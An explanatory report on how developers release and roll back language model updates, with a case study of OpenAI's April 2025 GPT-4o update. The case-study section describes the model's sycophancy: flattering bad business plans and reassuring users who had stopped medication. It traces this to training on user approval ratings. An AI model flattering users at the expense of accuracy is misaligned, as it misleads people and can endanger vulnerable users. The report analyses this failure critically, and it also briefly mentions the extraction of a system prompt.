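# Rolling Back Deployed Language Model Updates: Cases from 2023 to 2026

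## What a model update changes and how it is released and reversed

On 29 April 2025 OpenAI announced in its *Model Release Notes* that it had reverted the latest update to GPT-4o, one of the language models behind the ChatGPT assistant, because the updated model's answers were overly agreeable. A language model is a program that computes a reply to a text using billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer their models through consumer apps such as ChatGPT and through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send text to a model and receive the answer. In both cases the developer can change the system while people are using it.

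An update is any change to a system in use that alters its answers. If the updated system is worse than the one it replaced, engineers call this a regression. The developer can respond with a rollback, or reversion, which returns users to the earlier version of whatever changed. It can also fix forward, leaving the faulty version in place until a repaired one replaces it, or withdraw the whole model from service. While it prepares one of these responses, it may apply a mitigation, a quick partial remedy such as an extra line of instructions to the model.

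Software engineers rolled back faulty releases long before language models existed, but the practice is harder with learned systems because nobody can tell from a new set of weights how the behaviour will differ. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes the difficulty from the perspective of a supplier, the network company Cisco. Retraining a model does not guarantee consistent behaviour, so a new version may block an input that the old one allowed, and the supplier needs a gradual release and many observations to detect such changes.

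### The layers of a deployed system

An answer depends on the model's weights and on the instructions, serving software, product code and filters around them. The developer can change any of these other parts without changing the weights. The meaning of "the earlier version", and what the developer must have kept to restore it, depends on which part changed.

To restore a model's earlier weights, a developer must have kept the file that contains them and software that can still run them. Training involves chance, so repeating it would produce a similar model at best. In June 2025 OpenAI rolled back a version of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models, less than a week after deploying it. OpenAI had intended that version to improve the length of the model's answers.

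The system prompt is the set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt in May 2025 so that the model would call the image generator when a user wanted a picture. In January 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it also edited the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make the default personality more conversational. To reverse such a change, a developer needs only the old wording, which any version-control system preserves if the developer records every edit.

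The serving stack consists of the hardware, compilers, sampling code and request routing that run the weights. At each step the weights yield a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the sampling code picks one token. An error in that code can therefore degrade answers even when the weights are unchanged. To reverse a change to the serving stack, the developer must still have the earlier build of the software and its configuration, and sometimes a particular type of chip.

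Some faults are hard to assign to a single layer. On 25 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company fixed a bug in image encoding, the step that turns a picture into numbers for the model. The bug had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The fix changed results under the same two model names, and OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. Both models had been released only three days earlier, so there was hardly an earlier version to go back to.

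A router chooses which model answers a message, which is separate from the request routing in a serving stack that chooses the machine. In 2025, when a message showed acute distress, OpenAI used its router to send it to a slower reasoning model. From 3 October 2025, it sent many of these messages to an updated GPT-5 Instant instead. To undo such a change, a developer needs the old routing rules and the old destination model, still running and with enough capacity for the extra traffic.

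The harness is the product code that manages a model's context, tools and settings. One setting, thinking time, controls how long a reasoning model works before it answers. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI lowered the Standard and Light levels for GPT-5.2 Thinking after observing that users preferred faster responses. It also lowered the Extended level by mistake. It restored Extended on 4 February, 25 days later, and left the intended reductions in place. A developer can easily restore a setting once it knows the setting has changed, so it needs a record of the settings in force as well as of the changes it meant to make.

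Safety filters check what users send and what the model returns, and block some of it. Cisco's filters consist of text patterns, trained detection models and the logic that combines their results. Users can mistake a stricter filter for a model that refuses more requests, and restoring the model's old weights will not loosen the filter.

These layers also depend on one another, because developers write a system prompt for a particular model and tune a filter to its typical output. Restoring one layer while leaving the others at their current version may create a combination that has never run before. To roll back safely, developers need a record of complete combinations that worked and when each was in service.

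### Snapshots, aliases and pinning

Companies that build on an API want to decide when their model changes, so model developers let them request a model by either a snapshot identifier or an alias. A snapshot is a fixed version of a model with its own dated or numbered identifier. An alias is a name that the developer can point at a different snapshot without the customer doing anything. Calling a specific snapshot instead of an alias is known as pinning.

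Anthropic changed how it identifies models with the 4.6 generation. For earlier models, the identifier `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` names a snapshot, and the shorter `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent one. Anthropic typically moved such aliases to a new snapshot within a week of its release, and recommended the dated identifiers for production. Identifiers since the 4.6 generation carry no date. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself the snapshot rather than an alias, and that an updated model gets a new identifier.

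Anthropic promises to keep only the weights and configuration behind an identifier fixed. It may still change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, so pinning an identifier does not prevent every change in behavior. Anthropic tells customers that if a previously stable identifier starts to behave differently, an infrastructure update is the most likely cause. This limit matters for several of the later cases.

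OpenAI lists many of its older API models under both an undated and a dated name, such as `gpt-5` and `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, while its changelog lists the GPT-6 models under undated names such as `gpt-6-sol`. It also offers an alias, `chat-latest`, that points to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI introduced the alias in May 2026 and moved it to new snapshots in June, August and October. Customers who call it receive ChatGPT's updates at roughly the same time as ChatGPT's users. OpenAI recommends other models for production.

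Google sorts its Gemini models into four groups. Stable names point to a specific model and "usually don't change", though in October 2026 Google began to route requests for two generally available Gemini models to newer ones. Preview models may serve in production but come with shorter notice, and experimental ones can disappear at any time. A "latest" alias moves to each new release of its model line after two weeks' notice by email. The new release need not be stable. In January 2026 Google pointed `gemini-pro-latest` and `gemini-flash-latest` at preview models. Google Cloud's *model versions* page describes a more cautious auto-updated alias that always points to the latest stable model.

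Pinning a snapshot protects a customer from updates only as long as the developer keeps running it. As of November 2026, OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available API model, three months for specialised variants and image models, and as little as two weeks for previews. It reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. Google promises at least two weeks' notice for previews. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page sets a minimum of 60 days' notice for publicly released models, and requests to a model fail once it is retired. Cloud partners that run the same models themselves, such as Amazon Bedrock, set their own dates. Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new ones but has committed to preserving the weights for the long term. It could therefore in principle load a retired model again for a rollback, but its customers could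 not.

Consumer apps usually don't offer pinning. A ChatGPT user may be able to choose a model by name, but OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026 and GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 without renaming either. When it removed the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026, it automatically moved open conversations to the successor models. Claude's web interface also shows no fixed version identifier, so for *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) had to log the visible model name and the time of each test. One of their database functions passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 and failed a check for safe encoding the next day. They interpreted this as a sign of an unannounced infrastructure change. With three to five runs per prompt, the failure could equally have been ordinary variation in the model's output, which they concede is hard to distinguish from an update.

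These apps probably lack pinning for two reasons. Each additional version occupies machines, which is the reason Anthropic gives for retiring models in general. Product features also change along with models, so a developer that let users stay on old versions would have to maintain the old features too. For example, when OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, it dropped support for canvas, a workspace for writing and coding, and paying users who wanted to keep canvas had to use older models for a limited time. Without pinning, users of a consumer app cannot roll back an update themselves and have to wait for the developer to do it.

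### The stages of a release

A careful developer runs several checks on a finished update before releasing it for general use, usually starting with artificial tests that need few resources and moving to more demanding tests under real conditions. Cisco's account describes such checks in detail, although it concerns filters rather than the weights of a large language model.

The developer first evaluates the new version offline by running it on a fixed set of prompts and comparing its scores with those of the old one. Swanda and colleagues measure changes in false alarms, the share of attacks caught and the overall rate of blocked inputs, and people then review the cases in which the two versions disagree. These separate checks are useful because a single average can hide a loss in one category when the others remain stable. In a small test by Chishti and colleagues, with 25 prompts on three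 kinds of programming task, code for databases and logins remained stable across Claude versions while output in JSON, a strict data format, often broke.

The next step is hands-on testing, in which staff or outside testers converse with the model and look for faults that nobody has written a test for. This can miss rare faults because testers hold relatively few conversations. If a fault occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance of encountering it at least once in *n* independent conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a fault that occurs in one conversation in a thousand, 500 test conversations give a chance of about 39 per cent, and a developer needs some 3,000 to reach 95 per cent. The chance of detecting the fault may be lower, since a tester who encounters it may not recognise it.

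Shadow running supplies the missing volume. The new version answers copies of real requests, but users see only the old version's answers. Cisco runs its new filters this way before any customer depends on them. The method works better for filters, which can judge each message as it arrives, than for chat models. In a chat, from the second message onwards, the user is replying to what the old version wrote, so the new version never receives replies to its own answers.

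In a canary release, the new version answers a small share of real traffic while the developer watches for faults. This is the first stage at which an error can harm users, and the small share limits the harm. Assuming even traffic, a fault that reaches 1 per cent of users for three days affects as many user-hours as one that reaches everybody for 43 minutes.

An A/B test may involve the same number of people but has a different purpose. The developer randomly assigns users to the new or the old version and compares, say, their ratings or how often they return. Because the assignment is random, the developer can attribute a large enough difference between the groups to the update. The test measures only what the developer has chosen to count, and only while it runs, so an update that pleases people for a week but harms them over a month can pass.

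In a full release, developers extend the new version to everyone, again usually in portions, and monitor it for as long as it is in service. They watch automated signals such as error rates, refusals and blocked content, and they read complaints. The o4-mini rollback of June 2025 began after OpenAI's automated tools detected an increase in content flags. Cisco allows several days to weeks for its whole sequence when it changes a detection model, but moves faster with simple text patterns because it can predict their effect.

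Developers don't have to go through every stage, and they may be tempted to skip some when a change looks small. OpenAI accidentally reduced GPT-5.2's Extended thinking time while deliberately adjusting two neighbouring settings.

API customers can also test an update themselves before switching. OpenAI advises them to run representative requests through the old and new models and compare outputs, speed and cost. Chishti and colleagues propose a gate that holds back an update if any category of task falls below a threshold, for example a 95 per cent pass rate for database code and full compliance for data formats. They say that they chose the thresholds by intuition and that the same prompt sometimes passed in one run and failed in the next. Customers can use such a gate only if they can decline the update by pinning the old version.

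### Rolling back the weights

Reverting a model's weights is a larger operation than reverting a system prompt, which only requires replacing text. Much of a weight rollback depends on decisions made before the fault appeared.

A rollback requires old weights that can still be loaded. Cisco installs each new version of a filter next to the previous one, leaves both unchanged, and can switch customers back immediately. This is much more expensive with large language models. A model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each takes up a terabyte. Storing that on disk costs little, but each running copy occupies the memory of several accelerator chips, and a popular service needs many copies. A developer can revert almost immediately if it keeps a full second set of machines idle with the old weights loaded. If it has reassigned those machines, it has to load the weights again first.

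How long the loading takes depends on spare capacity. Suppose a service needs 1,000 running copies to meet demand and has room for 100 more. The developer loads 100 copies of the old version into the spare room and moves a tenth of the traffic to them. This frees the machines running 100 copies of the faulty version, which the developer can then reload with the old weights. Replacing all 1,000 copies takes ten rounds, or two if there is room for 500 more. If the developer goes faster than the spare capacity allows, users get slower answers or have requests refused.

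Developers move traffic back to the old version in stages even when they have the capacity to move it all at once. They may have changed the tools, filters or system prompt since that version was last in use, and a small first stage shows whether it still works with the current ones. A severe fault is a reason to use fewer, larger stages, because users who have not yet been moved keep receiving faulty answers.

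Open conversations can usually continue after a rollback. A language model stores nothing in its weights between messages. The app sends it the transcript each time, so the restored version can take over mid-conversation, as newer models did with ChatGPT's GPT-5.1 conversations. But the transcript still contains what the faulty version wrote, and language models tend to continue in the manner of the preceding text. A long conversation may therefore retain some of the fault after the rollback, though a new one will not.

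Developers cache the intermediate results that a model computes for the opening of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. OpenAI made 24 hours the default storage time in May 2026 for customers without a zero-data-retention arrangement, and added a 12-hour option in October. These results work only with the weights that produced them, so a developer rolling back an update has to keep the two versions' caches apart or discard the newer version's. Until the restored version has built up its own cache, it must process long prompts from the beginning, which adds load when capacity is already short.

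Finally, the developer has to check that the old behaviour has returned. One comparison is enough for Cisco's filters, which give the same output for the same input. Because a chat model's answers vary, the developer has to repeatedly run the test that exposed the fault and compare the fault's rate with records from before the update. As calculated above, if 3,000 sampled conversations contain no instance of the fault, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that it occurs in fewer than about one in a thousand. If the fault still occurs as often as it did before the rollback, the cause was probably in a layer that the developer did not restore.

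### Three intervals

This report uses four points in time to compare the speed of reversals. Release is when an update begins to reach ordinary users. Recognition is when the developer concludes that the update has made the system worse, which may be weeks after users start to complain. First mitigation is the earliest step that reduces the fault for users. Full restoration is when all users have the earlier behaviour again or, if the developer fixes forward, a repaired version.

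This yields three intervals: from release to recognition, from recognition to the first mitigation, and from recognition to full restoration. The first depends on testing, monitoring and the willingness to believe complaints. The second and third depend on what the developer kept and how much capacity it has. Because they both start at recognition, the total time during which at least some users had the faulty version is the first interval plus the third. If the developer applies no interim remedy, the first mitigation occurs when some traffic first returns to the old version.

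Published dates are often not enough to separate detection time from repair time. For GPT-5.2's Extended thinking time, OpenAI gave the dates of the mistake and the correction, 25 days apart, but not the date it noticed the mistake. Most of those 25 days could therefore have gone to either detection or repair.

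## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published enough dates for its GPT-4o update of April 2025 to show how long it took to find the fault and how long to repair it. The fullest account is OpenAI's post of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began releasing the update in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday the 25th. Staff monitored early usage and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday the 27th they had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt to mitigate the problem. On Monday the 28th they began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

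Chief executive Sam Altman said the rollback had reached all free users overnight and would reach paying users later on Tuesday 29 April (The Decoder, 2025). OpenAI did not explain this order in either of its two posts about the episode. Free users probably made up most of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, so starting with them would have ended the fault soonest for the largest group. OpenAI said it took 24 hours over the rollback to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

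OpenAI therefore recognized the problem about three days after release. It made the first mitigation within hours and completed the rollback about two days later. At least some users had the faulty weights for about five days, with a changed system prompt for the last part of that time.

### Sycophantic answers

The fault was sycophancy, a model's tendency to seek the user's approval at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines it as excessive alignment with the user's point of view, even when that view is false, unethical or harmful. A sycophantic model may praise poor work, abandon a correct answer when the user objects, or encourage a plan it should question.

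Users published many examples within days. One had asked about a plan to sell "shit on a stick" as a gag gift. The model called the idea "absolutely brilliant" and "genius" (Willison, 2025), and according to the title of the user's post, it also recommended investing $30,000. Another user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" would make a good business, and the model replied that it had potential. More worryingly, the model reassured people who told it that they had harmed animals or stopped taking their medication, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*.

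People share the most striking answers, so these examples show how bad the fault could be but not how common it was. OpenAI gave no rate in either post. It said that the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could endanger users' mental health or lead them to rely on the model emotionally.

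### The cause in training

OpenAI had released five major updates to ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o since May 2024, all focused on personality and helpfulness. For each one, engineers tested many small adjustments to the training process separately and then combined them into a single model. The training starts from a base model already trained on a large body of text. OpenAI first fine-tunes this model on examples of good answers written by people or by other models. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

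OpenAI's reward signals include measures of whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. The company also decides how much each signal counts. For the April update, it added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually marks a real failure, but users also tend to favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

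A simplified example shows how changes that are harmless separately can do this in combination. Suppose that the total reward for an answer is *w* × *P* + (1 − *w*) × *U*, where *P* is its score on the primary signal, *U* is its score for user approval, and *w* is the weight of the primary signal. An honest answer scores *P* = 0.8 and *U* = 0.5, and a flattering one scores *P* = 0.5 and *U* = 0.9. At *w* = 0.9 the honest answer earns 0.77 and the flattering one 0.54, so training favours the honest answer. The order reverses when *w* falls below about 0.57. Engineers then make three changes, each of which lowers *w* by 0.12. Any one of them alone leaves *w* at 0.78, where the honest answer still earns clearly more. All three together lower *w* to 0.54, where the flattering answer earns 0.68 and the honest one 0.66. Testing each change separately would not have revealed the reversal.

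These numbers are invented, and OpenAI did not disclose its real weighting or what its primary signal measures, but its explanation has this form. The update combined candidate improvements involving feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested individually. Memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations, had made sycophancy worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

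How much each change contributed remains uncertain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without one of the changes to see whether the sycophancy disappeared. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives a simpler account. It reports that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. User approval is central to both accounts, but they differ on whether it would have been enough to cause the fault without the other changes.

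It is also unclear how new the use of ratings was. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* of 29 April, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of how it teaches its models, and said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback this time. In a second post three days later, it said that the April update had added a reward based on these ratings. Both statements can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings differently, for example to select training examples. Willison took the second post to mean that the ratings had never influenced the model in this way before, which surprised him because OpenAI had been collecting them for years.

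### OpenAI's review before the launch

OpenAI's engineers created many candidate versions of the update with slightly different training recipes. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the engineers kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations and tested them on some ChatGPT users. OpenAI called the version that did best HH internally. The company relied on four kinds of check before releasing an update, and only one gave any warning about HH.

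The offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good, including those for behaviour. However, none of OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec explicitly discourages it. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as models mirroring their users and users relying on models emotionally, but had not yet made this work part of the release process. A test for sycophancy was feasible at the time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that a researcher had identified the risk of sycophantic models in 2021 and that Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

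The safety evaluations could block a launch, but OpenAI had designed most of them to detect direct harm by a malicious user. They also covered high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide and health. The person at risk from a sycophantic answer is usually a well-meaning user with an ordinary request, which a test built around malicious requests would not include. OpenAI had evaluations for some other kinds of misbehaviour, such as hallucination (invented facts) and deception, but it used them mainly to track progress, not to block a release. It did not publish the update's safety results, but HH presumably passed the safety checks, because OpenAI runs them before it gives a candidate to users.

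In the A/B tests, OpenAI compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the small group of users who received the new version, HH, preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The tests measured user approval, so they could hardly have exposed a fault caused by training on that approval.

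The warning came from hands-on testing, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks" and leaves to experienced staff who know the Model Spec well. According to OpenAI, the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Some were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. Its members found HH too eager to prolong the conversation and to validate the user in over-the-top language, and three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

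The difference between these accounts matters because a vague sense that something is wrong is easier to overrule than a named fault. OpenAI's wording allows both to be true, since staff may have discussed sycophancy on Slack without recording it as a formal test result. The newspaper's account relies partly on employees who spoke anonymously, though several of them agree on the main points. OpenAI wrote its account within a week of the rollback, when it had an interest in presenting the warning as faint. The version in which staff named sycophancy seems somewhat more likely, because excessive validation is a change of tone and the staff who noticed it were responsible for tone.

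Some expert testers had doubts about the update, but its evaluations were good and test users were satisfied, so OpenAI launched it. In its post of 2 May, the company called this the wrong decision. It had some reason to launch, since a few testers can be wrong about what the public wants and an A/B test records the reactions of real users. But the testers were the only people checking for anything like sycophancy, so good results on the other checks were no evidence against their doubts. A short delay would have given staff enough time to measure what the testers had noticed, for instance by giving the old and new versions the same hundred bad business plans and counting how often each approved.

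OpenAI was also poorly equipped to notice the fault after release. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its investigations team at the time searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, although Altman posted on the day of the release that it had improved the model's "intelligence and personality". Complaints began immediately. OpenAI says it monitored both internal signals and user feedback that weekend, but does not say which led to its decision on Sunday.

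### The system prompt as a stopgap

The system prompt was the only part of the deployment OpenAI could change on Sunday night, before it was ready to move any traffic back to the old weights. OpenAI did not publish the wording, but a user known for extracting hidden instructions from chatbots had captured the prompt before and after the change, and Willison put the two versions side by side.

The old prompt instructed the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences over the course of a conversation, "try to match the user's vibe", converse naturally, and show genuine curiosity. OpenAI replaced this passage with instructions to engage "warmly yet honestly", be direct, "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery", and maintain professionalism and "grounded honesty".

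The change led to a public misdiagnosis. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had now found an antidote. This suggested that the old prompt had caused the sycophancy, and Willison at first believed so. OpenAI later confirmed that the line about the user's vibe was not the cause and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround during the rollback. Other observers reported that the line had been in the prompt long before the sycophancy appeared.

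The line may still have made the fault worse, because a model trained to seek approval could go further in matching the user's mood than its predecessor did when given the same instruction. Testing this would require running each set of weights with each of the two prompts, and OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

OpenAI said the new prompt was meant to reduce much of the harm quickly, but gave no figures for its effect. A system prompt can discourage a tendency without removing it from the weights, and its influence may fade as a conversation grows longer and the prompt makes up a smaller share of the model's context. OpenAI did not say whether it kept the new wording after the rollback. If it did, users then had the old weights with the new prompt, a different system from the one they had used before 24 April.

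### How good the restored version was

OpenAI told users on 29 April that they were now using an earlier version "with more balanced behavior". Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as a version from late March, which staff called GG, and report that GG was also sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose the gains GG had brought in mathematics, science and coding.

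A post by Altman, quoted by Fortune, supports this. He wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", although parts of it were very good. If HH was the last of these updates, the one before it was presumably GG. The company's description of GG as more balanced could still be accurate, since it requires only that GG was less sycophantic than HH. There had been signs of trouble in March, while GG or its predecessor was in service. Altman and other executives received a surge of emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to investigate. Jason Kwon, the company's strategy chief, later said the emails had alerted it to behaviour it had not seen before.

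The few tests of the restored version by people outside OpenAI were informal. A reporter for CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT after the rollback whether it thought she was a god. It offered to explore the idea metaphorically, then added that no evidence supports the literal claim. In May, *What Happens If You Tell ChatGPT You're Quitting Your Job*, by Tangermann, described a Reddit user who proposed a business that would match spare jar lids with jars. ChatGPT urged him not to leave his job for it. Tangermann's own tests for the magazine Futurism gave mixed results. When he proposed having people mail in the coins from their piggy banks to be pooled, ChatGPT warned him that postage could exceed the value of the coins and that the scheme might attract regulators. But it called a service for peeling other people's oranges "quirky and fun", and it congratulated him on his boldness when he said he had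 quit his job to pursue it.

The orange-peeling answer shows that sycophancy could still occur in May, but not whether it had become rarer, because nobody had repeatedly asked the April version the same questions for comparison.

Steven Adler had more relevant experience, having led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities before he left the company. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025), published on 8 May, he criticised OpenAI for not having tested for sycophancy and asked what such tests would have found. Tangermann quotes him as saying that the restored model's sycophancy problems were "far from fixed" and that OpenAI might even have "over-corrected", which would mean that the model had begun to resist users when it should have agreed. A model may be too agreeable on some subjects and too contrary on others, in which case its average score for agreement could look normal.

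Researchers can no longer settle the matter by testing the old versions, because OpenAI did not preserve public access to them. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) traces their history in the API. On 27 March 2025, OpenAI made the version then used in ChatGPT available under the alias `chatgpt-4o-latest` and said it planned to bring the improvements to a dated snapshot. By August 2026 it had not issued one, and the most recent fixed snapshot of GPT-4o was from November 2024. OpenAI removed the alias in February 2026. Researchers comparing GG with HH now have to rely on published answers or OpenAI's records.

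GG remained the default version after the rollback, and people continued to have harmful conversations with ChatGPT through the spring and summer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with it. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. The cases are not sorted by model version, and the crises may have had other causes, so the count does not measure how much harm GG did. But some of these people had talked to ChatGPT for many hours a day over weeks or months, which suggests that an answer about a silly business idea was a poor test of the risk. In August, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, which then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

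### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In the post of 2 May, OpenAI committed itself to several changes in how it reviews updates:

- It would formally approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and hold back a model for faults such as hallucination, deception or a bad personality even if the only evidence was indirect or qualitative and the A/B results were good.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases add an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model before its release.
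- It would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, add evaluations for sycophancy to the release process, and measure more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

In its earlier post of 29 April, OpenAI had also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback, to let users choose between several default personalities, and to explore ways to include broader public opinion in ChatGPT's default behaviour.

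The best evidence that OpenAI acted comes from its evaluations. In August 2025 it published a system card, a report on a model's safety testing, that included sycophancy results for GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model. On a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could elicit a bad response, the most recent GPT-4o model scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in early A/B tests. Preliminary results showed that it was 69 per cent less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o for free users and 75 per cent less common for paying users. These tests addressed a specific failing in April, when OpenAI had measured whether users liked a model's answers but not whether the answers were sycophantic.

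These figures are OpenAI's own, and they compare two models without establishing an acceptable level of sycophancy. They also indicate how much sycophancy remained after the rollback. More than three months after OpenAI withdrew the faulty update, the baseline version of GPT-4o scored nearly three times as high as its successor on the fixed test. OpenAI may have changed GPT-4o again in the meantime, so the baseline was not necessarily GG.

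Outside researchers also found GPT-5 safer, though they studied mental health rather than sycophancy in general. A Stanford laboratory and the non-profit Common Sense Media compared the two models in October 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition, but missed harmful patterns that emerged over a long conversation. An MIT group found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated mental health crises.

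OpenAI extended its testing further that autumn. The *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), published on 27 October, compared the default model of 15 August with the version of 3 October. OpenAI had worked on the later version with more than 170 mental health experts, and it reported 65 to 80 per cent fewer responses that fell short of its standards for conversations about mental health. One of the new evaluation sets covered emotional reliance, which in May OpenAI had addressed only in its research. The company had also begun to search conversations for signs of distress, which it had not done in April. In a sample taken after the release of GPT-5, it found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 per cent of users, which would correspond to about 560,000 people, though this is not an estimate of how many people ChatGPT had harmed.

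By 2026 OpenAI was also drawing some of its safety tests from real conversations. For GPT-5.5, it estimated how often the model would produce prohibited content, using a de-identified sample that resembled actual traffic. This method would also suit testing for sycophancy, which often appears in responses to ordinary requests that a tester might not think to include.

OpenAI has at least partly kept its promise to communicate. Its release notes for 2026 include changes as small as the edit to GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt and the adjustments to thinking time. It also introduced the choice of personalities, which by November 2025 included "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". The promise to block launches is much harder to check. If OpenAI held back an update because its testers disliked the model's personality, the public would normally never learn about it.

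The commercial pressures that had favoured HH persisted. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it after users objected. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that on 14 October Altman announced a new version of ChatGPT that could have a personality more like the one people had enjoyed in GPT-4o. He added that it should act like a friend only if the user wanted that. That month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told all employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. His message, which four employees described to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

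## The return of GPT-4o after the GPT-5 launch

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new version of GPT-4o because it judged that version faulty. In August, by contrast, it restored GPT-4o because some users preferred it to GPT-5, a newer model that did better in OpenAI's own tests, including those for sycophancy. OpenAI had begun removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August, and by 12 August all paying users, but not free users, could choose it again.

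### The first five days

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, GPT-5 began rolling out to free accounts and the paid Plus, Pro and Team plans on 7 August 2025, with the Enterprise and Edu plans to follow. It became the default for all logged-in users. GPT-5 was a single system with a router, the "autoswitcher", that sent each message to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. Paying users could also select the reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, themselves.

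OpenAI removed eight older models from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the reasoning model o3. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that OpenAI gave no notice period and that accounts lost the old models as soon as they received GPT-5. When users reopened their old GPT-4o conversations, ChatGPT continued them with GPT-5. API customers kept the old models.

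OpenAI wanted to remove the model picker, the menu in which users had to choose between names such as GPT-4o and o3. Willison thought this was reasonable, since many people had never switched from the default GPT-4o, by then more than a year old, and so had never seen what newer models could do. But the plan made the whole product depend on the router, which failed on the first day. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman wrote on 8 August that the autoswitcher had been out of service "for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result. He did not say which model answered messages during the outage, but since the answers got worse, the fast model probably handled many questions that needed the reasoning model.

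Users also had complaints unrelated to the failure. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Plus Users Can Keep Using GPT-4o After Complaints About GPT-5* lists replies that were too short, usage limits that ran out too quickly, tasks that GPT-5 could not complete and a lack of personality compared with GPT-4o. The Decoder reported that some users suspected OpenAI of using the router to steer expensive requests towards cheaper models, and that paying customers at first had a sharply reduced quota of reasoning requests. Because these faults lay in different parts of the system, restoring GPT-4o could help people who missed its tone but not those whose questions the router had sent to the wrong model. Users could hardly tell the causes apart, because ChatGPT did not make it clear which model had answered.

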